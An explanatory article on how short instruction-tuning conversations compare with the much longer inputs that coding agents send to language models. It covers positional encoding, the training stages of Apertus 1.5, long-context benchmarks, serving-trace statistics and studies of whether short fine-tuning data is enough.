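# Short instruction-tuning data and long production inputs in language models

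## Context windows, training stages and where length enters

Large language models learn most of what they know from ordinary text. They learn to behave as assistants later, from a far smaller collection of example conversations, most of them short. Once trained, a model can receive inputs tens of times longer than those conversations, and researchers disagree about how much harm the mismatch does.

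Suppose developers tune a model on conversations of about a thousand tokens each. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. A programmer then connects the model to a code repository and works with it for an afternoon. By evening, each new message reaches the model along with the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the whole conversation so far, a dozen source files and the output of each test run, for a total of 80,000 tokens, or about 60,000 words. A rule near the top forbids changing the database schema. No tuning example showed the model how to obey a rule 79,000 tokens back, so whether it obeys this one depends on the abilities it gained in earlier training and on how the tuning affected them.

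The session fits easily into a current context window, the largest number of tokens that a model can take in at once. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a window of 262,144 tokens for Apertus 1.5, a pair of open models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. A window of that size guarantees that the software accepts the input, but not that the model uses what is in it.

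### Attention and position

In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, information passes from one token to another through attention. Each attention layer multiplies the vector that stands for a token by three learned matrices. These projections yield a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query at position $i$ meets the key at every position $j$ up to $i$, and the match between them sets a weight:

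$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions in a query or key. Each token's weights over itself and all earlier tokens add up to 1, and the layer passes on the weighted average of their values. So when the model writes a line of code, the schema rule can influence that line directly only if some query gives the rule's tokens enough weight.

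Length makes this harder, even apart from any effect of position. Suppose one relevant token outscores all the others by a margin $\Delta$, and the others tie. To receive half of the total attention weight among $n$ tokens, it needs $\Delta = \ln(n-1)$, which is 6.9 for a thousand tokens and 11.3 for 80,000. A margin just large enough for half the weight in the thousand-token conversation would yield about 1.2 percent in the 80,000-token coding session. Real scores do not tie exactly, but a relevant token still needs a larger margin when there are more tokens.

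The formula also contains nothing about word order. Most models encode it with rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model compares a query with a key, the two rotations partly cancel, and the result depends on the distance between the tokens. Pair $m$ rotates by $b^{-2m/d}$ radians per token, where $b$ is a constant called the base frequency, so rotation slows as $m$ increases and the last pairs hardly move.

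Slowly rotating pairs cause problems at long distances. A pair that needs 60,000 tokens for a full turn rotates no more than 49 degrees within training sequences of 8,192 tokens. At a distance of 40,000 tokens, it reaches 240 degrees. No training example corrected the query and key projections at that angle, so the resulting scores can be arbitrary. Engineers usually respond by raising $b$, which slows the rotation. If the same pair now needs 400,000 tokens for a full turn, a distance of 40,000 tokens gives 36 degrees, which is within the range covered in training. The base for Apertus rose from 500,000 to 4 million, and Xu and colleagues also raised a separate scaling factor from 8 to 32.

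Changing the constant alone is not enough, because it also alters the angles for every short distance the model has already learned. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports that changing it in Meta's Llama-3-8B without further training lowered the model's score on grade-school mathematics problems from 44.7 to 40.1. The paper also reports that extension methods with minimal training fail even simple retrieval tests, and that a model needs billions of tokens of long documents to learn retrieval robustly.

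Some developers avoid rotary encoding (RoPE) in part or altogether. Hybrid models keep full attention in a few layers and use linear attention, or a close relative that also takes less compute, in the rest. NVIDIA (2025) left RoPE out of the attention layers in its Nemotron 3 models because the other layers already carry implicit information about order. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) compares hybrids pretrained at a length of 4,000 tokens and reports that the way they combine layers with and without an explicit position signal is important to their performance on long inputs.

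### The stages of training, and the length of each

Developers train a model in stages, each with its own training sequence length, the fixed number of tokens in each sequence. Apertus 1.5 is a useful example because its developers published the training recipe. The amounts below are for the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model.

| Stage, in order | What the model learns from | Sequence length (tokens) | Amount |
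|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Text, images and audio | 8,192 | About 4 trillion tokens |
| Context extension | The same kinds of data, long documents, synthetic tasks | 32,768, then 65,536, 131,072 and 262,144 | About 239 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example conversations | 16,384 | About 159 billion tokens |
| Long-context supervised fine-tuning | Short and long conversations | 262,144 | About 35 billion tokens |
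| Reinforcement learning | Its own answers, checked by programs | No long documents | About 1 million attempts |
| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse answers | 2,048 for the prompt, 2,048 for the answer | 242,688 prompts |
| Charter alignment | Written feedback on its own answers | Up to 4,096 | 8,354 prompts |

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet reliably answer requests. Developers keep sequences short at this stage partly to save compute. Full attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling a sequence's length quadruples the attention computation. Apertus 1.0, from which version 1.5 continues, was trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens.

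Context extension continues pretraining on longer sequences. For Apertus, it used about 6 percent as many tokens as the continued pretraining before it, and most of those tokens came from that earlier stage's data mixture. The rest came from long documents and synthetic exercises, such as restoring the order of a document's shuffled sections. By the end, the base model had been trained on sequences of up to 262,144 tokens.

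Supervised fine-tuning (SFT, also called instruction tuning) then trains the model to imitate the assistant's replies in example conversations. For Apertus, the sequence length during SFT drops to a sixteenth of what the model has just learned to handle. Xu and colleagues added the long-context SFT stage afterwards because the 8B model had lost most of its long-range retrieval ability during ordinary SFT.

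In reinforcement learning, the model learns by trial instead of imitation. It writes several answers to a prompt, a program checks them against a known solution or runs them as code, and the update makes the successful ones more likely. In preference training, a judge ranks answers, and the update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Apertus uses direct preference optimization (DPO) for this. Xu and colleagues state that neither stage trains on long documents.

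NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano uses longer sequences at every stage, but their lengths shrink in the same order: 512,000 tokens in continued pretraining, 256,000 in SFT and inputs of up to 32,000 in reinforcement learning. In both recipes, the longest sequences come before or during fine-tuning, and training on the model's own answers uses much shorter ones.

### Packing and loss masking

Developers pack several examples into one training sequence, so a sequence length of 16,384 tokens does not mean that any conversation in the data is that long. The text conversations that Apertus replays from its SFT mixture average roughly 1,700 tokens. A sequence holding only one of them would be mostly empty, whereas about ten would fill it. Apertus packs examples with a best-fit-decreasing rule, which places the longest first and then fills the remaining gaps with shorter ones.

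The document boundaries inside a packed sequence affect what the model learns from it. In the pretraining stages of Apertus, a mask stops tokens from attending to any document but their own, and position numbering restarts at each boundary. Under those rules, a thousand-token example trains the model only on distances of up to a thousand tokens, however long the packed sequence is. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues used 64K-token chunks from single documents as their long data and packed short documents together into sequences of the same length (K here stands for 1,024). Only the single-document chunks contain sentences that depend on others 50,000 tokens earlier.

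Loss masking narrows the signal further. The loss is the quantity that training reduces, and in SFT it usually counts the assistant's tokens alone:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens the assistant writes and 0 for system prompts, user messages and tool output. The masked text remains in the model's input, but the loss excludes predictions of it. In a long example, the share of tokens that count toward the loss can be tiny. Xu and colleagues estimate that answers make up about 0.3 percent of their synthetic exercises at 32,768 tokens and 0.05 percent, or about 130 tokens, at 262,144.

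Those few tokens can still be useful for training. Each prediction depends through attention on everything before it, so an error in one answer token adjusts how the model weighs the whole input. But a billion tokens of long-context SFT data may contain very little supervised text, so the total token count is a poor measure of how much supervision a model has received.

### New positions and lost abilities

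Suppose the developers in the coding case pretrained their model at 8,192 tokens and skipped context extension. At token 80,000, the rotary angles would be ones that no stage of training covered, and the model may miss the schema rule or produce gibberish. The base model would have failed on the same input before tuning, so the thousand-token conversations did not cause this failure.

Now suppose they extended the window to 262,144 tokens, confirmed that the base model could find facts 79,000 tokens back, and only then tuned it on the same short conversations. If this model breaks the rule, unfamiliar positions cannot be the reason. Either the tuning damaged the model's ability to find distant facts, or the model kept that ability but never learned to apply it when acting as an assistant.

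SFT can damage long-range retrieval because it normally updates the query and key projections that such retrieval depends on. The loss on a thousand-token conversation does not measure how well the model matches tokens 79,000 positions apart, so those matches can weaken without any sign in training. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) describes this kind of drift in hybrid models after SFT on reasoning traces, the written step-by-step working that some training answers include.

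If the model instead kept its retrieval ability but failed to apply it, it could still find the schema rule when asked directly, yet write the forbidden change because every instruction it was trained to follow was only a few hundred tokens away. Asking for the rule is a quick check, since a model that quotes it correctly and then breaks it can still retrieve it. The check is rough because attention can locate the rule more easily from a direct question than from an edit that happens to fall under it.

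Two problems complicate comparisons of scores before and after tuning. Context extension can succeed only partly, so a model with a large window may never have used all of it well. A base model's scores can also understate its ability. Gao and colleagues extended a model with increasing amounts of data and tested it at several points. The gains from further training on answering questions from retrieved passages and on ranking passages became clear only after SFT on short chat data. Without SFT, the model failed altogether at summarization and at questions about whole books, because a base model does not follow the request.

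### Needle tests, RULER and HELMET

The needle test, or needle in a haystack (NIAH), is the oldest of the common checks. Greg Kamradt built it to test how well a model recalls information from a long context. The tester hides one sentence in long filler text and asks the model to retrieve the information in it. In a typical version, the filler consists of essays, the hidden sentence is "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345", and the tester asks for the number at the end. The test works at any length because the tester can add as much filler as needed.

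The plain needle test is also easy. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models on a wider set of synthetic tasks at lengths from 4K to 128K tokens. Almost all had near-perfect scores on the plain needle test, but only half performed satisfactorily on the wider set at 32K, although all claimed a window of at least that size. *Jamba-1.5* (2024), the technical report on another hybrid model, divides RULER's 13 tasks into eight needle variants, one tracing task, two tasks of counting frequent words and two of question answering among distracting paragraphs. The tracing task scatters assignments through the filler: X1 = 12345, later X2 = X1, later still X3 = X2, with a second chain that starts from 54321. The model has to name every variable that holds 12345, so it must follow links whose text does not contain the number.

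Hsieh and colleagues append the opening of an answer to each RULER task, so that a model does not refuse or start explaining, and they count an answer as right if it contains the target string. These choices make RULER mainly a test of retrieval, with much of the assistant behaviour removed. However, the added opening does not always prevent refusals. The Jamba team could not reproduce the published scores of Google's Gemini Pro, and when they read its outputs they found that it often refused or failed to answer. A low score can therefore come from a model that located the target string but refused to answer.

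*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark closer to real use, with seven categories: synthetic recall, answering from retrieved passages, answering with citations, re-ranking, learning a task from many examples, questions about long documents, and summarization. In a re-ranking item, the model receives a search query and shuffled web passages, enough to fill up to 128K tokens, and must output the identifiers of the ten most relevant passages in order. The model has to compare passages across the whole input and keep to the output format, so a single successful lookup is not enough.

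The harder tasks show differences between models that don't appear on a needle test. Gao and colleagues report that the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 both score 100 percent on the needle test, but 37.0 and 49.2 respectively on HELMET's re-ranking task. HELMET also includes worked examples in its prompts so that base models can attempt most categories, which lets a developer run the same tasks on a model before and after SFT.

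## How long training examples and production inputs are

The previous section's hypothetical thousand-token conversations and 80,000-token coding session are close to published figures. Text conversations in the tuning data for Apertus 1.5 average about 1,670 tokens. At one deployment of the open model GLM-5.3, the median request from an AI agent contains between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, about 30 to 60 times the Apertus average. This ratio varies considerably with the unit, the kind of average and the traffic measured.

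### Ways of counting

A training example usually holds a whole conversation, from the system prompt to the last reply, while a production request holds only the conversation so far. Models keep nothing between requests, so the software calling them resends the entire history each time, along with anything new. This matters little in a short chat but a great deal for an agent, a program that runs the model in a loop and executes its tool calls.

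If a coding session starts with a 24,000-token request and its input grows by 1,750 tokens at each of the next 40 requests, the last request is 94,000 tokens long. A server log would list 41 requests with a mean input of 59,000 tokens and a total of 2.4 million, but the session contains only about 94,000 tokens of text. As training data, it would be a single example of about 94,000 tokens.

The growth rate in this example is realistic. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from 43 developers who use Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. When the input grew from one model call to the next, it grew by an average of 1,719 tokens in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex. Almost 96 percent of all input tokens in these logs were history that the server had already processed and cached. Most serving studies call each model call a request, but *TraceLab*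 calls it a step and uses "request" for a user's task, which takes 8.8 calls on average.

The choice between mean and median also matters, because lengths are very uneven. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FineServe*, found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the length follows a bell curve, fits input lengths on a commercial model marketplace. Suppose such a distribution has median $M$, and the logarithm has standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

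$$\text{mean} = M e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

and half of all tokens belong to items longer than $M e^{\sigma^2}$. With a median of 1,000 tokens and an illustrative $\sigma$ of 1.5, the mean is about 3,100, and half the tokens belong to items longer than about 9,500. The typical item is short, but the typical token comes from a long one.

Serving logs record input and output separately, while the length of a training example includes both. For agents, the difference between input length and total length is negligible, since the median output in the TraceLab logs is 214 tokens. The difference can be larger for chat with a reasoning model, because logs usually count the model's reasoning as output. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) counts it this way in its study of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models.

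### Training examples

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned on one dataset, UltraChat, a public collection of chat conversations that average 1.2K tokens and never exceed 4.1K. Apertus 1.5 is more informative because Xu and colleagues publish length ranges, token totals and example counts for everything in its long-context SFT stage, which combines long examples with replayed short ones. The table below shows the figures for the 8B model. Some rows combine several rows from the original, and each mean is the row's total tokens divided by its number of examples.

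| Type of example | Examples | Tokens | Mean length | Shortest to longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text conversations | 1,119,142 | 1.87 billion | 1,670 | 26 to 108K |
| Short tool use | 16,013 | 44 million | 2,740 | 119 to 16.4K |
| Short image examples | 7,415,947 | 21.55 billion | 2,910 | 108 to 16.4K |
| Short audio examples | 730,285 | 726 million | 990 | 105 to 8.19K |
| Long synthetic text tasks | 2,679 | 343 million | 128,000 | 64.7K to 262K |
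| Long tool use | 122 | 19 million | 158,000 | 131K to 260K |
| Long image examples | 68,017 | 7.10 billion | 104,000 | 16.4K to 262K |
| Long audio examples | 133,463 | 3.57 billion | 26,700 | 8.15K to 52.7K |

The text conversations are a subset of the mixture from the main SFT stage, which contains 3.7 million text samples. Only about 30,000 of those samples have three or more turns, so more than 99 percent have one or two. Text is also shorter than the rest of that stage's data. In the 8B model's main run, it made up 13.6 percent of the sequences but 7.8 percent of the tokens, so the average text sequence was a little over half as long as the overall average.

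Tool use is the training category that most resembles agent work, and most of it is also short. Examples from Toucan, the largest tool-use source in the stage, average about 2,200 tokens, while those from EnvScaler, a much smaller set, average about 12,200. Only 122 tool-use examples, all from the OpenSeeker dataset, are as long as the inputs coding agents routinely send.

In the stage as a whole, the long classes make up about 2 percent of the examples but 31 percent of the tokens. The mean example has about 3,700 tokens. The token-weighted mean, which is the average length of the example containing a randomly chosen token, is at least 31,000 tokens. It is higher because the few long examples contain so much of the text.

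Images and audio account for nearly 99 percent of the long examples. Apertus represents both as sequences of discrete tokens, which presumably make up much of the examples' length. Long synthetic text tasks contribute about 1 percent of the stage's tokens. The stage is also much smaller than the one before it, and the long classes make up roughly 6 percent of the about 194 billion tokens in the two SFT stages combined.

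### Production inputs

The GLM-5.3 figure comes from *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (Gretz, Halfon and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at IBM Research and Red Hat measured about 2.2 million agent requests over four days. Confidentiality rules limited them to histograms with 20 length ranges, so they could report only that the median input was between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and the median output between 200 and 500. A second four-day window gave nearly the same distribution.

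Other agent traffic has even longer inputs. In WEKA, a public trace with 94,298 requests from main agents, the median input is between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens, and about a third of the requests exceed 200,000. Gretz and colleagues also recorded agents using GLM-5.3 itself on four benchmarks. Each set of recordings matched the deployment's input lengths better than WEKA did, but none matched them fully. In one of the four, DeepSWE, most inputs were between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens.

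Part of a production input is there before the user types anything. In the recorded sessions on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the input always opens with about 17,000 tokens of tool definitions, followed by a system prompt of 26,000 to 27,000 characters. At roughly four characters per token, the two together come to about 24,000 tokens, 14 times the length of the mean Apertus text conversation.

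The TraceLab logs cover 357,161 model calls between September 2025 and June 2026. The median call reads about 119,000 tokens of cached history and 875 new ones. The mean input is about 154,000 tokens overall, about 203,000 for Claude Code and 122,000 for Codex. When a session nears the model's context limit, the agent replaces its history with a summary, a step known as compaction. This happened at least once in 18.4 percent of Codex sessions and 4.5 percent of Claude Code sessions. Zhu and colleagues note that the difference fits Codex's shorter context limit.

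Long sessions dominate these figures. The median session has one user-initiated call and 15 tool-initiated calls, but the mean number of tool-initiated calls is 73.6, and one session in a hundred has more than 1,100. A randomly chosen call therefore probably comes from an unusually long session. *SMETRIC* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same skew in a much larger population. It covers two clusters that serve a paid coding-agent product on Bailian, Alibaba's model platform, between 10:00 and 12:00 on 29 May 2026. Agents rather than people triggered most of the requests, and a quarter of the sessions accounted for more than 80 percent of the tokens.

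Inputs are far shorter in traffic that includes ordinary chat. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) analysed every text request to Chutes, a platform for open and user-deployed models, from April 2025 to April 2026. The 6.12 billion requests contained 35.8 trillion input tokens, or about 5,850 per request, and the mean output was about 410 tokens. The requests came from chat, role-play, reasoning and agents. Chutes users run MiniMax-M2.5 heavily for coding and agent work and DeepSeek-V3.2 mainly for chat and role-play, and MiniMax-M2.5 receives longer inputs and produces shorter outputs. Agent requests raise the mean, so a typical chat request is probably shorter than 5,850 tokens.

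The study's evidence on whether inputs are growing is mixed. Nixon and colleagues list a shift toward longer inputs among their main findings, but their monthly percentiles show inputs broadly stable, with a median in the thousands of tokens. Median output fell from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100. When they group users by joining date, newer users tend to send longer prompts. A platform's average input length can therefore stay flat while a growing number of its users work with long inputs, if older heavy users still send most of the requests.

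The FineServe data come from a similar market and cover 1.48 billion requests to dozens of models over four months. Scientific questions make up nearly half of the requests in a classified sample, while programming is one of the smaller categories. Zhang and colleagues fit curves that relate output length to input length. The curves level off at inputs of about 5,000 tokens for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, and about 8,000 for large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some. An input of 8,000 tokens is long for this marketplace, but a coding agent's tool definitions alone would be longer.

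These populations cover only part of the market. Chutes, FineServe and the GLM-5.3 deployment mostly or entirely serve models with public weights, which accounted for only about a third of tokens on OpenRouter by late 2025. TraceLab covers proprietary models, but its 43 developers recorded their own research work, much of it building and evaluating computer systems, so they aren't a representative sample of programmers.

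The task labels are also less certain than the token counts. Aubakirova and colleagues use a Google classifier that reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, and the FineServe labels come from the same service with the same limit. If an agent's request opens with a long system prompt, those characters may include none of the user's task. Estimates of how much traffic is programming or agent work should therefore have a wide margin of error.

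### The ratio between them

The table sets the figures side by side. Its last column divides each length by the Apertus text mean of 1,670 tokens.

| Item | Number of items | Typical length in tokens | Multiple of 1,670 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat conversation | | Mean 1,200 | 0.7 |
| Apertus text conversation | 1.12 million | Mean 1,670 | 1 |
| Apertus short tool-use example | 16,013 | Mean 2,740 | 1.6 |
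| Request on Chutes, all uses | 6.12 billion | Mean input 5,850 | 3.5 |
| Agent request to GLM-5.3 | 2.2 million | Median input 50,000 to 100,000 | 30 to 60 |
| Coding-agent call in TraceLab | 357,161 | Mean input 154,000 | 92 |
| Agent request in WEKA | 94,298 | Median input 100,000 to 200,000 | 60 to 120 |

The mismatch is modest for mixed traffic. A request of 5,850 tokens fits inside a 16,384-token training sequence, and many Apertus examples must be longer than that. Agent inputs, however, are tens of times longer than the usual training example.

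The figure of 30 to 60 compares a mean with a median, but the two medians still differ by at least a factor of 15. Lengths are never negative, so no more than half of a collection can exceed twice its mean, and the median Apertus text conversation therefore has at most about 3,340 tokens. The factor is probably above 30, since a few long items usually pull the mean of such data above the median.

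At most about one in 30 of the text conversations can reach 50,000 tokens, because a larger share would by itself push the mean length above 1,670 tokens. By comparison, at least half of the agent requests to GLM-5.3 are that long.

Counting sessions instead of requests would remove the extra weight of long sessions. If the median coding session opens with 24,000 tokens and grows by 1,750 tokens on each of 15 calls, it reaches about 50,000 tokens. This rough estimate is still 30 times the Apertus mean, although the opening length and growth rate come from different sets of sessions. The ratio falls further if the training mean covers the entire long-context SFT mixture instead of only its text conversations. The GLM-5.3 median is 13 to 27 times that mixture's mean of 3,700 tokens.

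A harder problem is that the data and the traffic come from different models. GLM-5.3 was not trained on the Apertus conversations, and its own tuning data may contain far more long examples. Nobody has shown that Apertus receives requests of 50,000 tokens. Model families also split text into tokens differently, so the same file has a somewhat different length in each. Calculating a ratio for a single model would require both its tuning data and its traffic. Xu and colleagues note that even the strongest open models typically come without their training data, so the ratio can't be calculated for most of the models that agents use. The 30-to-60 figure is best read as a comparison between one well-documented training recipe and one kind of use with long inputs.

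### How much of a long example the model learns to write

Some long examples also provide less training signal than their length suggests, because loss masking limits training to the assistant's tokens. In an extreme case from Apertus's long synthetic text tasks, the model must give the original order of shuffled sections, and the correct answer takes about 14 tokens. The SFT stage for the 8B model includes 791 of these examples, totaling 92.9 million tokens. At 14 tokens per answer, the model trains on about 11,000 of those tokens, or 0.012 percent.

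The other two tasks ask for more answers per document, but each answer is just as brief. Answering how often a word occurs takes about six tokens, and an example contains five or ten such questions. Retrieving a planted fact takes about 25 tokens per turn. Xu and colleagues estimate that 0.05 percent of tokens are trained on in the longest context-extension step. If that share also holds for the SFT stage, its 343 million tokens of long synthetic text contain about 170,000 trained tokens. About 200 of the 1.1 million ordinary text conversations would supply as many if the assistant's reply made up half of each one. The true share may be somewhat higher, since the synthetic examples in SFT can be as short as 64,700 tokens.

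The model's output makes up a much larger share of a recorded agent session. In the TraceLab logs, the model writes about 520 tokens per call on average, including its reasoning. At that rate, the 94,000-token coding session described earlier would contain about 21,000 tokens written by the model. A developer who trained on every assistant turn would get some 1,500 times as many trained tokens from that session as from one document-ordering example, which averages about 117,000 tokens. Well over half of the session's trained tokens would come after the input had passed 50,000 tokens. Anyone working from these logs would have fewer tokens to train on, because the reasoning, which makes up 41 percent of Codex's output, is encrypted.

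Training on more tokens does not necessarily give a model more practice at using distant text. An agent's next command may follow entirely from the error message just above it, even at position 90,000, in which case training on that command teaches the model little about using the other 89,000 tokens. By contrast, the 14 tokens that restore a document's order depend on sections spread across the whole input. Neither the length of an example nor its number of trained tokens measures how much those tokens depend on distant text, and published length tables do not include this information.

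## The view that short instruction data is enough

Several groups that build long-context models have concluded, roughly, that a model doesn't need to learn about length during SFT. If so, agent inputs could be 30 to 60 times longer than the training examples without harm. In their account, a model learns to find and combine distant information during context extension, and learns what a reply looks like during SFT. A tenant who asks for the notice period in a lease wants one sentence, whether the lease has 2,000 tokens or 100,000. A model that learned to give that sentence on short documents can give it on long ones, provided it can still find the clause.

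The amounts of training make this view plausible. ProLong, the model that Gao and colleagues built from Llama-3-8B, received 40 billion tokens in context extension and 1 billion in SFT. Good long examples are also hard to produce. Annotators would have to read whole books or contracts, so developers usually have a language model write questions about long documents. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalizing From Short to Long* that this is paradoxical, because the quality of the data depends on a model that already understands long text. Training on good short examples may therefore work better than training on poor long ones.

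The argument assumes that context extension worked and that SFT does not undo it. Measuring the effect of SFT requires comparing scores from before and after it, on the same task and at the same length. Much of the evidence for this view lacks a matching score from before SFT.

### Better than a model without context extension

Early support for this view came from Meta. In *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (2023), Xiong, Liu and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 on 400 billion tokens, in sequences of 16,384 or 32,768 tokens depending on model size. They tuned the resulting model, Llama 2 Long, on the short-prompt data used for Llama 2 Chat, and compared it with Llama 2 Chat, which has a 4,096-token window. The table gives both models' scores on questions about research papers (Qasper), books and film scripts (NarrativeQA) and stories (QuALITY), and on summaries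 of television transcripts (SummScreenFD) and meetings (QMSum).

| Model and tuning data | Qasper | NarrativeQA | QuALITY | SummScreenFD | QMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 12.2 | 9.1 | 56.7 | 10.5 | 14.4 |
| Llama 2 Long, short chat data only | 22.3 | 13.2 | 71.4 | 14.8 | 16.9 |
| The same plus pretraining text | 23.7 | 16.6 | 76.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 |
| Short data plus long synthetic questions, loss on answers only | 35.7 | 22.3 | 59.3 | 12.2 | 13.4 |
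| Short data plus long synthetic questions, loss on the input too | 38.9 | 23.3 | 77.3 | 14.5 | 18.5 |

Llama 2 Long, tuned on short instruction data alone, beats Llama 2 Chat on all five tasks. Some of what it gained from context extension must have survived tuning, but the comparison cannot show how much, because a model that had lost half of those gains would still beat one that never had them. The comparison also omits the extended base model. Xiong and colleagues score base models elsewhere on four of the five tasks, and the 70B version reaches 79.7 on QuALITY. But most of those prompts include worked examples, and the tuning comparison gives no model size, so the two sets of scores cannot show how tuning changed performance.

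The remaining rows suggest that short data left room for improvement. Xiong and colleagues mixed in pretraining text to stop the model from forgetting its long-context training, and all five scores rose. The model may have forgotten some of that training when tuned on short data alone, although extra training on good text might have helped anyway. Long synthetic questions improved scores on four of the five tasks once the loss also covered the input, and Meta's final recipe included them. In this work, short data was "enough" to produce a decent model without paying people to annotate long documents.

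### Whether long examples add anything

The strongest result in favor of short data comes from ProLong. Gao and colleagues started from a model trained on sequences of up to 512K tokens and tuned it on UltraChat's short conversations. They then replaced part of the UltraChat tokens with synthetic long examples: 40 percent questions about a document, 30 percent questions over shuffled passages from it, and 30 percent book summaries. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated the synthetic data in one series, and the stronger Llama-3-70B-Instruct generated it in another. The averages below cover six tasks, three at 32K and 64K tokens and three at 512K.

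| Share of synthetic long data, by tokens | Average, 8B writer | Average, 70B writer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| 1% | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| 3% | 53.5 | 55.4 |
| 10% | 53.9 | 53.6 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 49.7 |

No mixture of UltraChat and synthetic data scores higher than UltraChat alone. Gao and colleagues conclude that even 1 percent of synthetic data hurts, but the evidence is stronger for large amounts. One percent of a billion tokens is only about 160 examples if each fills a 64K training sequence. Most of those tokens are masked input, so the examples supplied well under 1 percent of the training signal. A drop of 1.6 points from so little data could be ordinary variation between training runs, which the table does not measure. When the stronger model wrote the synthetic data, a 3 percent share lowered the score by only 0.3 points. A 50 percent share lowered it by 12.4 points with one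 model and 6.0 with the other.

The choice of short dataset affected scores more than adding a small share of long data did. The average score was 49.1 after tuning on Tulu v2, another public instruction set, and 45.2 after tuning on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users shared. When looking up a value in a 512K-token file, the model tuned on UltraChat scored 65.7 and the one tuned on ShareGPT scored 40.5. Gao and colleagues caution that UltraChat may not be the best choice for other models, so their result supports using it only with the base model they tested.

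That base model had also already been trained on plenty of instructions. The final ProLong run started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had instruction-tuned. Tulu v2 then made up 8 percent of the short component of the context-extension data, and the short component was 37 percent of the whole. Over 40 billion tokens, this comes to about 1.2 billion tokens of instruction data, slightly more than the SFT stage contained. SFT therefore had less to change than it would in a model that had only been through ordinary pretraining.

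At 128K tokens, ProLong averages 49.4 on HELMET, compared with 46.5 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose tuning included synthetic long examples. Meta also used 20 times as many tokens for long-context training. On RULER, Llama 3.1 scores higher, at 81.3 to ProLong's 71.9, though Gao and colleagues consider RULER the less reliable benchmark. The two models differ in far more than the length of their SFT examples, so neither result isolates the effect of that length.

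Gao and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why other groups benefited from long synthetic data. Those groups may have done too little context-extension training, so the synthetic examples served as additional training of that kind. Or they may have tuned on far more short data than ProLong's billion tokens, and needed some long data to keep the model from degenerating on long tasks.

Too little extension training does not explain Llama 2 Long well, since that model was extended on 400 billion tokens, ten times as many as ProLong, though in much shorter sequences. The heavy-tuning hypothesis implies that short data is safe only in modest quantities, which is consistent with much of the opposing view. Apertus 1.5 lost most of its long-range retrieval in SFT, and its main SFT stage was about 160 times as large as ProLong's.

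The long examples may also have been poor. Zhu, Chen and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B on UltraChat and measured its average score over eight tasks from LongBench, a benchmark of document questions and summaries. Adding LongAlign, a public set of synthetic long examples, lowered the average from 23.4 to 19.6. Adding another set, LongAlpaca, raised it only to 24.0. They attribute these results to the quality of the questions, not the length of the documents. To check, they tuned models on questions that a language model had written about given documents, once with the documents and once without them. Including the documents brought no further improvement, so the models were apparently learning little from them. ProLong's synthetic questions came from a similar procedure, in which the model writing the questions saw one random chunk of the document.

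### Short examples that depend on a document

Zhu, Chen and colleagues also ran a controlled test of length. They tuned a 7B Llama 2 model, with its window extended to 64K tokens, in four ways. They trained one version only on ShareGPT conversations. For the other three, they added 800 needle examples, with the needle either alone or surrounded by about 1,000 or 64,000 tokens of distracting essay text, depending on the version.

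Training on 1,000-token distractors was enough for scores above 90 percent on all four needle tasks at 32K. This is the clearest demonstration that behaviour learned on short inputs can transfer to much longer ones. Removing the distractors disrupted the transfer, presumably because a model trained on the needle alone gets no practice in ignoring other text. The version trained on 64,000-token essays still performed best. Its scores were nearly perfect throughout, and its lead was largest on the hardest task at the greatest length.

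This study did score the untuned model at the same lengths, and the result weakens the simple form of the view. As inputs grew, the model tuned on ShareGPT alone scored below the untuned model on three of the four tasks. ShareGPT was also the weakest of the three short datasets in ProLong. The benefit on long inputs came from training on short examples that require searching a text, rather than on short chat as such. These needle examples also used the same question format and filler essays as the test, so the model had practised this exact task.

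A test on more natural material partly reduces that worry. The group took human-written questions and answers and had GPT-4o-mini write a background passage of up to about 2,000 words for each, with the answer placed among distracting details. Adding 1,600 of these examples to UltraChat raised the LongBench average for Llama-3.1-8B from 23.4 to 37.7. Joining nine unrelated passages to each example raised it only to 38.6, so the short examples produced 94 percent of the gain from the longer ones.

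However, the questions came from the training sets of the same eight tasks, so some of the improvement must come from the model learning what kind of answer each task expects. Scores on other tasks rose less, from 71.4 to 76.2 on QuALITY and from 91.6 to 96.5 on a needle task with several values to find. The LongBench comparison has no score from before SFT.

### Scores before and after tuning

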